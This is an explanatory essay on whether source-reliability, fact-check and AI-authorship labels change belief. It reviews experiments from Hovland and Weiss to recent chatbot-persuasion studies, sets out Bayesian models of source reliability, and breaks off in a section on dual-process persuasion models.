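# Do warnings that a source is unreliable change what people believe?

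## What is a source label, and how is its effect measured?

A source label is a statement about who or what a message comes from that bears on how much to trust the message. Examples include a reliability rating beside a news outlet's name and a line naming the government that funds a social media account. Psychologists have tested such statements since the 1940s, first with films and newspaper articles, and more recently with news ratings, deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) and chatbots. A label can lower people's opinion of a source, their belief in what the source told them, or both, so the effect an experiment finds depends heavily on which of these it measured.

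For example, a reader might see an invented claim that burglaries rose by 12% after a town switched its streetlights to LED lamps. The claim might appear under any of four notices.

| Notice | What the reader learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "This outlet has a poor record." (source label) | The outlet has often been wrong before | Whether it is wrong this time |
| "Fact-checkers dispute this." (veracity label) | People who examined the claim doubt it | Whether the outlet's other reports deserve trust |
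| "An AI wrote this." (authorship label) | How the text came about | Whether the burglary figure is true |
| "The operator told this chatbot to persuade you." (forewarning of intent) | What the chatbot is trying to do | Whether its facts are true, and which facts it left out |

A source's poor record is evidence against its claims, but often weak evidence. If an outlet gets three stories in ten wrong, a reader who rejects all ten will reject seven true ones. A veracity label rates the claim itself, but fact-checkers are also a source, and the reader may not trust them. *Toolbox of individual-level interventions against online misinformation*, a review of 81 papers, accordingly lists source-credibility labels separately from warning and fact-checking labels.

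Authorship labels carry the least information about truth. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, note that disclosure rules require only a statement that content is synthetic. They argue that such a label categorizes an item without providing evidence about the item itself. A reader may still find the claim less believable because of their own belief that AI text is error-prone.

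A notice of persuasive intent also describes the source, but it covers the source's aim in one conversation rather than its track record. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people before a political conversation that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may "present information in a biased or selective way". This warning could be apt even if every fact the chatbot then offered were true.

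### Trustworthiness and expertise

If source labels work, they do so by changing source credibility, which is how far the audience perceives a source as trustworthy and expert. *Processing political misinformation* defines expertise as the extent to which a source is able to give accurate information, and trustworthiness as the extent to which it is willing to give information that it believes correct. Patients may accept that a cardiologist paid by a drug company has expertise but doubt that she is willing to tell them what she believes. An honest neighbour with a theory about heart disease is willing but lacks the expertise. Credibility also varies with the subject, and *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) defines it in relation to a specific context.

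The notices in the table differ in which of these parts they call into question. A notice that a chatbot was instructed to persuade casts doubt on its trustworthiness but not its expertise. A poor record might reflect carelessness or dishonesty, and the notice alone doesn't show which. It is unclear whether a notice of AI authorship makes a source more or less credible. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, set out to test two opposite predictions: that readers would trust a machine less than a person, or that they would consider it technically sophisticated and believe it at least as much.

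*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), which tests language models rather than people, makes two further distinctions. The first is between the credibility of a source and the credibility of its message, since a respected newspaper can print something implausible. The second is between presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, and reputed credibility, which rests on reports from third parties. A label adds a third party's report to the assumptions a reader already has, so a bad rating can do little to change the view of a reader who already assumed the worst of an outlet.

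### The standard experiment

Researchers isolate the effect of a label by showing people the same message under different, randomly assigned labels and recording their beliefs before and after. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran an early version with history students at Yale. The students read articles on four disputed topics, and the experimenters varied the name at the end of each. An article on whether a workable atomic submarine could yet be built was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. Five days earlier, the students had filled in a seemingly unrelated national opinion survey that asked for their views on the four topics and their ratings of many sources. About 94% rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, against about 1% for *Pravda*.

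In earlier work on US Army films, viewers who thought a film was propaganda changed their opinions less. But people who suspect propaganda may be hard to persuade whatever they watch. Randomly assigning the source name each person read solved this problem by putting suspicious people in every group.

Hovland and Weiss found that opinion moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when the article carried a trusted source's name and 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. The difference measures the effect of the name. But everyone compared had read an article, and some of the movement might have happened without one, so the design cannot show how much of the article's influence remained when the source was distrusted.

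People sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to a message. News may break between the two questionnaires, or someone may drag a slider carelessly the first time and more thoughtfully the second. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against each person's starting view, except for people near the middle of the scale, for whom the direction was random. Someone who carelessly answered 95 will probably answer a little lower next time, and because the chatbot was arguing downward, that drift looks like persuasion. Orchinik and Rand therefore caution that the total change in their study is not a clean estimate of the chatbot's effect, although comparing warned and unwarned people does give a clean estimate of the warning's effect.

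The remedy is to add a third group that never sees the message. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued about immigration or the minimum wage, while a placebo group watched a video unrelated to politics or looked at a blank page.

### How much influence did the label remove?

Suppose that belief in the streetlight claim, on a scale from 0 to 100, averages 40 among people who never saw it, 60 among people who read it with no label, and 52 among people who read it with one. The message added 20 points and the label took away 8:

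share of influence removed = (60 − 52) / (60 − 40) = 8 / 20 = 40%

The other 12 points, or 60% of the influence, remain. Without the group at 40, a researcher could report only that belief fell from 60 to 52, a drop of 13%, which would make the label look much weaker than it was.

The same calculation can be applied to real data. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) gave 292 people fictional news stories, some of which contained a false claim. They scored how far people's later reasoning relied on the claim, from 0 to 10. The average was 4.11 when the story didn't contain the claim, because the claims were plausible enough for people to partly assume them anyway. It was 6.87 when the claim went unchallenged and 5.17 when the story revealed that its source had a conflict of interest. The false claim added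 2.76 points, and revealing the conflict of interest removed 1.70 of them, or 62%. If the drop were measured from zero instead of from 4.11, it would be 25%.

These percentages can mislead when the message itself had little effect. If it moved belief by only 2 points, a 1-point difference between groups, which chance can easily produce, becomes a 50% reduction. Orchinik and Rand divide by the before-to-after change among unwarned people, so if some of that change was drift in the chatbot's direction that would have happened anyway, their percentage also understates how much of the real persuasion the warning removed. Whether 40% was the right reduction depends on how often the source is wrong, and can be worked out with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

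### Belief is only one of the outcomes

Some studies have participants rate the source, for example by asking how far they would trust a particular doctor in future. Others ask how accurate the message is, how strongly participants support the policy it argues for, or how willing they are to share it. Ecker and colleagues used a more indirect test. After presenting a story about a supposed menopause drug, they asked participants whether health insurance should cover the drug. People tend to answer "yes" only if they are still relying on the claim that it works.

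A label may affect some of these outcomes and not others. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article on universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy and interest in the policy, but had no statistically significant effect on support for it. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were no less inclined to use or share the advice. Ratings of a source generally change more easily than beliefs do, so a study that measures only ratings may make a label seem more protective than it is.

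Changes in attitudes are an imperfect guide to changes in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that chatbots could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but saw no evidence of a correlation between a chatbot's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A source label might therefore weaken a message's effect on one without changing its effect on the other.

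Participants may also guess what the experimenter is looking for. Mitrevska and colleagues point out that a visible label makes this easy, and that people can change what they report without changing their minds. To guard against this in his study with Weiss, Hovland posed as a guest lecturer collecting material for a class on communication. In one of their studies, Orchinik and Rand also had participants choose which of two housing organisations should receive a $100 donation.

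### Discernment

A warning may lower belief in a false claim only because it makes people doubt everything, including true claims. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend measuring discernment, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones.

Suppose people rate true headlines at 70 and false ones at 40, so discernment, the difference between the two ratings, is 30. After a warning, they rate true headlines at 60 and false ones at 30. A study that showed them only false headlines would record a 10-point improvement, even though discernment is still 30. Guay and colleagues argue that such a warning could do more harm than good outside the laboratory, because true news is far more common than false news. They concede that subtracting one rating from the other treats believing a falsehood and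 doubting a truth as equally bad, and they ask researchers who weigh the two differently to say so in advance.

This concern matters because people already lean slightly toward doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, found that people distinguish true news from false rather well, with accuracy ratings for the two differing by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 standard deviations. Training can make people more doubtful still. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a re-analysis of experiments on *Bad News*, a game about misinformation tactics. In all but two cases, the re-analysis found that players became more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false.

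Measuring how a source label affects discernment requires several items from the labelled source, some true and some false, so experiments that use a single message cannot measure this effect.

### When a study finds "no effect"

Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A non-significant difference between labelled and unlabelled groups may mean that the label had little or no effect, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect its effect. Psychologists often overlook the second possibility. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a non-significant finding took it to mean there was no effect.

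The confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, is a better guide. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) advises researchers to decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter and then test whether the data rule out effects that large. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that in the usual version of this test, the 90% interval must lie entirely within the limits set in advance.

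Gallegos and colleagues planned their study of 1,601 Americans to detect a difference of 3 points on a 100-point scale of policy support. Support differed by 0.11 points between people who saw an AI label and people who saw no label, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. This is good evidence that the label made no important difference if 3 points is the smallest effect that matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of 1 point. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, so the interval is consistent with the label removing up to about 18% of their influence.

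Orchinik and Rand's results show the opposite risk. In their first study, a general warning reduced persuasion by a statistically significant 1.81 points (interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the second, smaller study, the same kind of warning had a larger estimated effect, a reduction of 3.23 points, but the result fell just short of significance. Its interval ran from a reduction of 6.51 points to an increase of 0.04 and contained the first study's entire interval, so the second study gives no reason to think that the warning had stopped working.

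## How far should a source warning change a belief?

A warning should lower belief in a claim by as much as it weakens the source's report as evidence. Suppose a reader has no idea whether burglaries rose after the town changed its streetlights, and gives the claim a probability of 0.5. The local outlet then reports that burglaries rose. How much the reader should change that probability depends on the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report was if burglaries had risen than if they hadn't.

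The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of such a source, which Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, compared with people's judgments. With probability r, the source is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise its reports have no connection with the truth, and it asserts the claim with probability a whether or not the claim is true. This gives:

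probability of the report if the claim is true = r + (1 − r)a

probability of the report if the claim is false = (1 − r)a

likelihood ratio = [r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. If a is 0.5 and r is 0.8, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so even odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. If a warning lowers the reader's estimate of r to 0.2, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so even odds should become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60. At r = 0 the ratio is 1, and belief stays at 0.50.

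The warning that lowers r from 0.8 to 0.2 should therefore remove 30 of the 40 points that the report added, or 75% of its influence. A reader who accepts the warning completely should still keep the other 10 points, so if a report still has some influence after a warning in an experiment, the participants haven't necessarily made a mistake.

The share of a source's claims that are true is higher than r because an unreliable source is sometimes right by luck. If a is 0.5 and the claims are as likely to be true as false, that share is (1 + r)/2, so an outlet that gets three in ten such claims wrong has an r of 0.4. In the earlier streetlight example, belief averaged 40 without the report, 60 with the unlabelled report and 52 with the labelled one. For an outlet with an r of 0.4, Bayes' rule raises a belief of 40 to about 61, so readers who saw the report without a label were nearly right and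 the label made the others too doubtful. A belief of 52 would be right for an outlet that gets about 38% of such claims wrong.

The other quantity, a, is how likely an unreliable source is to make the claim whether or not it is true. An outlet that announces a crime wave every week has a high a. With r at 0.2 and a at 0.9, its report should raise belief only from 0.50 to 0.56. If unreliable outlets rarely make such claims and a is 0.05, the report should raise belief to 0.86 with the same r.

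### When a source's word should lower belief

In Bovens and Hartmann's model the likelihood ratio never falls below 1, so a worthless source leaves belief unchanged. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) explain in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that belief falls only if the source is more likely to assert the claim when the claim is false than when it is true, as a known liar would be. A second model, by the philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, allows for such sources, which Collins and colleagues call "anti-reliable".

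The first model can cover them with one more quantity, d, the probability that the source knows the truth and asserts the opposite. The report then lowers belief only if d is greater than r. For example, if r is 0.1, d is 0.3 and the source otherwise asserts the claim half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.6, and belief falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Few sources meet this condition, because carelessness alone doesn't make a source wrong more often than chance. That takes either knowledge of the truth or some systematic error.

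A source can be wrong most of the time without being anti-reliable. Suppose an outlet with an r of 0.2 specialises in startling claims, each with a prior probability of 0.05. Its report raises that probability to about 0.07, so the report is slight evidence for the claim, but about 93% of these stories are still false and readers should disbelieve them.

Collins and colleagues found that people sometimes find a claim less convincing when it comes from an unreliable source. They asked 99 people, most of them recruited through mailing lists at Lund University, to rate how convincing various claims were from 0 to 10. The participants then imagined hearing each claim from a particular person, such as a claim about cough remedies from a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and rated it again. Ratings rose by an average of 1.84 points when the source was reliable and fell by 0.72 when it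 was unreliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the rise was 2.23 points and the fall was 1.73.

There is a simpler explanation for this than anti-reliability. Participants first rated a bare statement, and they may have believed it as much as they would if an ordinary speaker had said it. Learning that the speaker was a poor source would remove that added belief without making the claim less likely than if nobody had said it. The materials make this plausible. According to a conference paper of the same title by Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), one unreliable source was a five-year-old with a toy weather station, who has no reason to deliberately misstate the temperature in Stockholm. Because the analysis averaged ratings across topics, it can't show whether the child's word lowered belief as the drug addict's did.

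### Claims as evidence about the source

People also judge sources by what they say, and Bayes' rule supports this. Suppose a source with an r of 0.8 makes a claim that had a prior probability of 0.05, and a is again 0.5. Either the source is reliable and the claim is true (0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04), or the source is unreliable and made the claim anyway (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10). The probability that the source is reliable falls to 0.04 / 0.14, or about 0.29, while belief in the claim rises from 0.05 to 0.32. The source's next claim will then carry much less weight. If that claim starts at 0.5, belief in it should rise only to 0.64, instead of the 0.90 it would have reached had r stayed at 0.8.

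A likely claim raises the probability that its source is reliable by less than an unlikely claim lowers it. If the claim's prior probability had been 0.95, the probability that the source was reliable would have risen only from 0.80 to 0.88.

Collins and colleagues tested this by having a Lund sample of 131 people rate the reliability of each source before and after hearing its claim. Ratings rose by 0.45 points after claims the researchers had chosen to be expected, such as drinking plenty of fluids for a cough, and fell by 1.12 after unexpected ones, such as taking valium. Among 79 Mechanical Turk workers, expected claims again raised ratings, by 0.51 points, but the fall after unexpected claims was only 0.20, with an interval from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22. The model may explain this smaller fall, because a claim that people find nearly as likely as not should lower its source's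 rating only slightly. When the researchers asked about the claims alone, the unexpected ones had an average rating of 2.96 out of 10 in the Lund sample and 4.31 on Mechanical Turk.

In the last experiment, with 416 people, the researchers did not mention reliability. Participants imagined overhearing someone make an expected or an unexpected claim, then hearing the same person make a second claim, for example that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. They rated the second claim 0.64 points higher on average if the first had been expected (interval 0.24 to 1.05). Nobody had told them the first claim was wrong, so they were judging the speaker less credible merely for saying something that seemed unlikely.

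Two readers can therefore draw opposite conclusions about an outlet from the same story. If both begin with r at 0.8 but one gives the story a prior of 0.95 and the other 0.05, the first reader's r rises to 0.88 and the second's falls to 0.29. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use a Bayesian model to show that different initial views of a source's reliability can also drive people's beliefs apart, even if their prior opinions don't affect how they process the evidence.

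Outside these simple scenarios, people's trust in a source may be harder to change than their belief in a claim. *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* reports that people revised their political beliefs in a nearly Bayesian way after seeing fact-checks, but their trust in news sources was more resistant to change, especially when the fact-check went against their politics.

### Testimony and argument

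The sources discussed so far offer only their word. A source may also give an argument, and a warning applies differently to one that readers can check for themselves. Collins and colleagues distinguish the value of a source's endorsement from the source's role in passing on evidence. For example, a doctor reading a test result needs to know whether the laboratory ever mixes up samples, regardless of what its staff think of the diagnosis.

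Suppose the outlet supports its claim with evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true (0.8) as if it is false (0.2). A reader who starts at 0.5 and can verify the evidence should move to 0.80, and should stay there even after learning that the outlet's assertions are uninformative. A reader who has to take the evidence on trust has less reason to believe the claim, because the outlet may have made the evidence up. The table assumes that an unreliable outlet would assert the claim, or report the evidence, half the time.

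| What the outlet offers | Belief if r = 0.8 | Belief if r = 0.2 | Belief if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its word alone | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Evidence that the reader can verify | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Evidence that the reader must take on trust | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The middle row leaves out the outlet's endorsement, which is right if the outlet knows nothing beyond the evidence it has presented. If the outlet has separate grounds for its claim, its endorsement is further evidence, and the two likelihood ratios multiply. Belief would then be 0.97 with r at 0.8 and 0.86 with r at 0.2. But a warning about the outlet's record shouldn't take belief below 0.80, however bad that record is.

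Whether a large drop in belief after a warning is correct therefore depends on how much of the message readers must take on trust. With most real messages, readers can check some of the argument but must trust the source for the rest.

### True facts from a biased source

Evidence can deserve less weight if a biased source chose it, even when the reader has verified it. Suppose the town has ten districts. If the new lamps cause burglaries, each district has a 0.8 chance of showing a rise, and if they don't, a 0.2 chance. If a neutral reporter picks one district at random and finds a rise, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the probability that the lamps cause burglaries from 0.50 to 0.80.

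A campaigner against the lamps checks all ten districts and publishes the figure for one where burglaries rose. If the lamps increase burglaries, the campaigner will almost certainly find such a district. If they don't, the chance that at least one district shows a rise is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The likelihood ratio is now only 1.12, so belief should move from 0.50 to 0.53, even though the published figure is as accurate as the neutral reporter's and would pass a fact-check.

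What the campaigner leaves out may also be evidence. If the campaigner would have published every rise, a leaflet that mentions only one district implies that the other nine had no rise, which counts heavily against the claim. A reader who looked up all ten districts would no longer need to worry about the selection. For other readers, a warning that a source is selective is relevant even if all its facts are accurate, as with Orchinik and Rand's notice about chatbots.

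People may find this sort of bias hard to detect without help. In *Mechanisms of mistrust* (2025), participants could sometimes tell lying sources from helpful ones even with uncertain feedback about the truth, but they needed clear feedback to learn a news provider's slant. A label that names the slant could give readers information they don't easily learn from experience.

### How closely do people follow the standard?

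People's judgments usually move in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. Hahn and colleagues, in an experiment described by Collins and colleagues, gave people arguments of varying quality for an invented energy drink, from either a circular email or an independent consumer watchdog. Good arguments from the watchdog were more convincing than they would be if people simply added the effects of argument and source. This pattern is expected if people multiply the two, as Bayes' rule requires. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which people's ratings of claims backed by an expert's opinion were broadly consistent with a Bayesian model's numerical predictions.

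A stricter test fixes the source's reliability in advance. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, 204 people chose repeatedly between pairs of slot machines, and a computerised agent told them whether they had won. They never saw the true result. Three-star agents reported the true result every time, two-star agents 75% of the time and one-star agents 50% of the time. These rates correspond to r values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The researchers explained the rates and quizzed participants on them before the task.

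Participants learned more from agents with more stars, as they should have. But they also learned from the one-star agent, whose reports carried no information. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after that agent reported a win than after it reported a loss, when the difference should have been zero. They also tended to believe good news from the two unreliable agents, whose reports of wins affected later choices. There was no clear sign that these agents' reports of losses did. Participants also learned more from the fully honest agent than the Bayesian models predicted, particularly just after hearing from the one-star agent.

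The one-star result may depend on how demanding the task was. Participants knew that the agent lied half the time, but nobody told them that this made its reports worthless, and they were tracking three pairs of machines at once. In a smaller study of 104 people, who tracked one pair at a time, the researchers found no evidence that participants learned from the 50% agent.

### Can it be rational to keep believing a retracted claim?

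Psychologists have often treated the continued influence effect, in which people go on using information after a retraction, as a bias. In *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020) argue that Bayes' rule sometimes requires it. A retraction is testimony that contradicts earlier testimony, and its source may also be unreliable.

Suppose a source with an r of 0.8 asserts a claim, raising belief in it from 0.50 to 0.90, and a second, equally reliable source independently denies it. The two reports cancel, so belief returns to 0.50. Trust in each source should also fall from 0.80 to 0.44, since at least one of them must be unreliable. If the second source instead has an r of 0.2, belief should fall only to 0.86.

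The two reports may also not be independent, because whoever issues a retraction usually knows about the original claim. A party spokesman, for example, might deny almost any accusation. If the second source has an r of 0.8 but, when unreliable, denies 90% of the accusations it hears about, its denial is weaker evidence. Belief should then settle at 0.62, which is 12 points above the starting level. That difference would be continued influence without any error of reasoning.

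Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019) asked 101 people how likely reliable and unreliable sources were to make false reports, and built models from the average answers. This was in a conference version of the work, *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*. Participants read news stories in which, for example, a police officer blamed a crash on the driver, and the same officer or someone else later withdrew the claim. The models predicted that belief should stay above its starting level after the retraction, while trust in the sources fell.

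The results support this only in part. Participants did trust sources less after a contradiction. When they rated their agreement with statements about the story, the retracted claim still influenced their answers, as is usual. But when the researchers asked directly for the probability of the retracted claim, the answers were lower than the models implied, and lower even than the estimated starting level. By that measure, people gave up the claim too readily. The starting level is uncertain, though, because the researchers worked it out backwards from another group's answers. Connor Desai and colleagues also report that many people accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, but very few could do the full calculation.

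In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 200 Americans instead of relying on group averages. The participants read that a prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe and that a second prosecutor had denied it. The accusation raised belief by about 8 points out of 100, less than the models predicted. After the denial, belief returned to within about 3 points of where it had started, which was not significantly different from what the models predicted. Sanna and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which a claim continued to influence people after it was corrected, when the person correcting it seemed less reliable than the person who had made it.

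### What the model has to assume

The main objection to this is that r and a are rarely known. With r at 0.2, a report could justify a belief of 0.56 or 0.86 depending on a, so a researcher who is free to choose the values can make very different reactions to the same label look rational. Asking participants for their own values removes that freedom, but it assumes they have values to report. Madsen and colleagues asked each person for 24 such probabilities. Sanna and colleagues asked participants, among other things, how likely an unreliable prosecutor would be to report a bribe that never took place. Some participants may never have considered the question and may have made up a number.

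A good fit is also limited evidence that people respond rationally to warnings. The correlation between Sanna and colleagues' predictions and people's actual beliefs was 0.51, so the predictions accounted for about a quarter of the variation. People would also move in the right direction if they followed a much cruder rule, such as believing a claim somewhat less when its source looks bad. And as Sanna and colleagues acknowledge, people whose beliefs are consistent with their own assumptions may still not be rational. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a careful newspaper invents its stories is being consistent when they ignore it.

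The model is easier to defend as a standard for labels than as a description of how people think, but labels seldom include the values it requires. "This outlet has a poor record" gives neither r nor a. An error rate would be more useful, although it depends on how surprising the outlet's stories are. The outlet with an r of 0.2 would be wrong about 40% of the time on claims that had a 50% chance of being true before it reported them, and 93% of the time on claims that had a 5% chance.

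## Do people discount a distrusted source, or do they weigh its arguments?

A warning that a source is unreliable is a reason to stop taking its word, but not to reject an argument that readers can check themselves. Psychologists have tested whether people make this distinction by varying the source of a message, its arguments, or both. People often judge a message by its source when they have little reason to think about it, and by its arguments when they have more reason to, but there are important exceptions.

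### Learning the facts but rejecting the conclusion

In their experiment at Yale, Hovland and Weiss found that people can learn what a distrusted source tells them without accepting its conclusion. Their main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Each student read four articles, two under trusted names and two under distrusted ones, which gave 122 readings of each kind. The articles dealt with atomic submarines, the sale of antihistamines without a prescription, the steel industry's responsibility for a steel shortage, and the effect of television on the number of cinemas. Each article had two versions, which used much the same facts to reach opposite conclusions, and either source could plausibly have written either version.

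After reading, the students answered four factual questions about each article. They got 3.36 right on average when they trusted the source and 3.26 when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the source affected what they thought the facts showed. Among students who already agreed with an article's conclusion, 71.7% said the facts justified it when they trusted the source, compared with 51.2% when they didn't. Among the other students, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%.

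The overall gap in opinion change, 23.0% against 6.6%, varied widely between topics. For atomic submarines, the net change (changes toward the article's position minus changes away from it) was 36.0% when the article carried Oppenheimer's name and zero when it carried *Pravda*'s. For cinemas, a film-gossip columnist whom few students trusted did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine, at 16.7% against 12.9%. Each topic figure comes from only 25 to 36 readings, so chance may account for some of the variation.

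Four weeks later, the students answered the same questions again. Agreement had fallen by 10.7 points for the trusted sources and risen by 7.4 points for the distrusted ones. This left total changes of 12.3% and 14.0%, so the source no longer made a clear difference to what the students believed. The late rise is an example of the sleeper effect, which Hovland and Weiss thought occurred because people stopped connecting the content with its source.

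Hovland and Weiss attributed the initial gap mainly to students rejecting the distrusted sources. But they conceded in a footnote that they had measured only a difference between two kinds of source, and that future research would need a neutral baseline. If an unsigned article would have changed opinion in 23% of cases, the distrusted names removed most of its influence, and a warning about a bad source would be useful. If it would have done so in only 6.6% of cases, the whole gap came from the prestige of people like Oppenheimer, and a warning would be useless because the distrusted names removed nothing.

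### Two models of when the source matters

Around 1980, psychologists developed two models of when people rely on a source and when they rely on its arguments. One was Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are willing and able to do this take the "central route", and their attitudes depend mainly on how good the arguments are. People who lack the time, knowledge or interest take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as an expert's name.

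Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. Systematic processing means examining the arguments, and heuristic processing means applying a simple rule, such as "experts can usually be trusted". The model adds the idea that people put in only as much effort as they need to feel confident in their judgment. It also allows both kinds of processing at once, so someone can examine an argument while giving its author some credit for being an expert.

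Both models predict that a source label will have the most effect on people who aren't thinking much about the message. Someone skimming headlines might dismiss a story about burglaries because the outlet has a bad rating, while someone deciding whether to buy a burglar alarm might read it closely and judge it on its evidence.

### Tests of personal relevance

Researchers have usually tested these predictions by making a topic matter more to some participants than to others. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates. The administrator then gave two or six arguments, either for sleeping much less than eight hours a night or for dividing the academic year into trimesters. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them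 a reason to think about it, and others expected to discuss a different one.

The results from 183 students roughly followed the predictions. Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments changed opinion by about 3.0 points on a 15-point scale and two arguments by about 1.3, while the administrator's likability had no significant effect. Among the other students, the likable administrator changed opinion by 2.59 points and the unlikable one by 1.18, while the number of arguments had no significant effect. However, an effect that is significant in only one group doesn't show that the groups differed, and Chaiken's direct tests found no significant difference between them in the effect of either likability or the number of arguments.

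Chaiken's second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, gave clearer results. The students read either one argument for trimesters from a likable administrator or five from an unlikable one. If the change would come too late to affect them, the likable administrator with one argument was more persuasive, by 4.68 points to 2.18. If it might come soon, the unlikable administrator with five arguments was slightly more persuasive, by 3.73 points to 2.78. This time the difference between the two groups was significant. But because the likable administrator always had fewer arguments, the experiment can't separate the effect of likability from that of the arguments.

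Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) pointed out in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* that people can notice that a message contains many arguments without considering whether any of them is good. They therefore kept the number at eight and varied the quality. They played 145 University of Missouri students a recording that proposed a compulsory final exam in each student's main subject. The strong version relied on evidence, such as a claim that these exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied more on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author's who had taken one of these exams and now had a prestigious job.

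The students also heard that the recording was based on a report, written either by a commission under a Princeton professor or by a class at a local high school. Half were told that the changes would start the following year, when the exam might affect them, and the other half were told that the changes would start in ten years. The table shows average support for the exam on a standardised scale, where zero is roughly the average across everyone in the study.

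| Arguments and source | Exam might start next year | Exam might start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam might affect, strong arguments raised average support by about 1.1 points compared with weak ones, and the commission's name raised it by only about 0.1. Among the other students, strong arguments raised it by about 0.3 and the commission's name by about 0.7. The effects of argument strength and the commission's name both differed statistically significantly between the two groups, although the difference for the commission's name was only just significant.

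Petty and colleagues also surveyed 18 students who heard no recording, whose average support was −0.18. When the exam was ten years away, average support was about the same among students who heard strong arguments from the high school class, and 0.40 among those who heard the same arguments from the commission. Neither average differed significantly from that of the students who heard no recording, so the comparison doesn't establish that the poor source cancelled the effect of good arguments. The neutral baseline that Hovland and Weiss wanted would require a different group, who heard the arguments without being told where they came from.

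The students' opinions of the source also depended on the arguments. They rated how qualified the author was on a scale from 1 to 11. The commission's name raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. One might expect arguments to have this larger effect if people treat claims as evidence about the person making them.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about warnings, because neither was designed to make people distrust a source. The high school class lacked expertise but had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Chaiken varied how likable the source was, although students in the first experiment also rated the likable administrator as more expert, more trustworthy and less biased.

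In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) challenge the division into two routes, arguing that people draw conclusions from a source's identity and a message's arguments through the same psychological process, using both as evidence. In the Missouri experiment, for example, the description of the source was about a sentence long, while the arguments filled a recording. Students with little interest in the exam may have relied on the source because it was the easiest evidence to use. If so, a long and complicated description of a source's record might influence only people who are paying close attention.

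### When the source changes how an argument reads

A source can influence people even when they pay close attention, because it can affect how they interpret the arguments. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, gave people a message with strong, weak or ambiguous arguments from a source of high or low credibility. They told some participants that the task was important and others that it wasn't.

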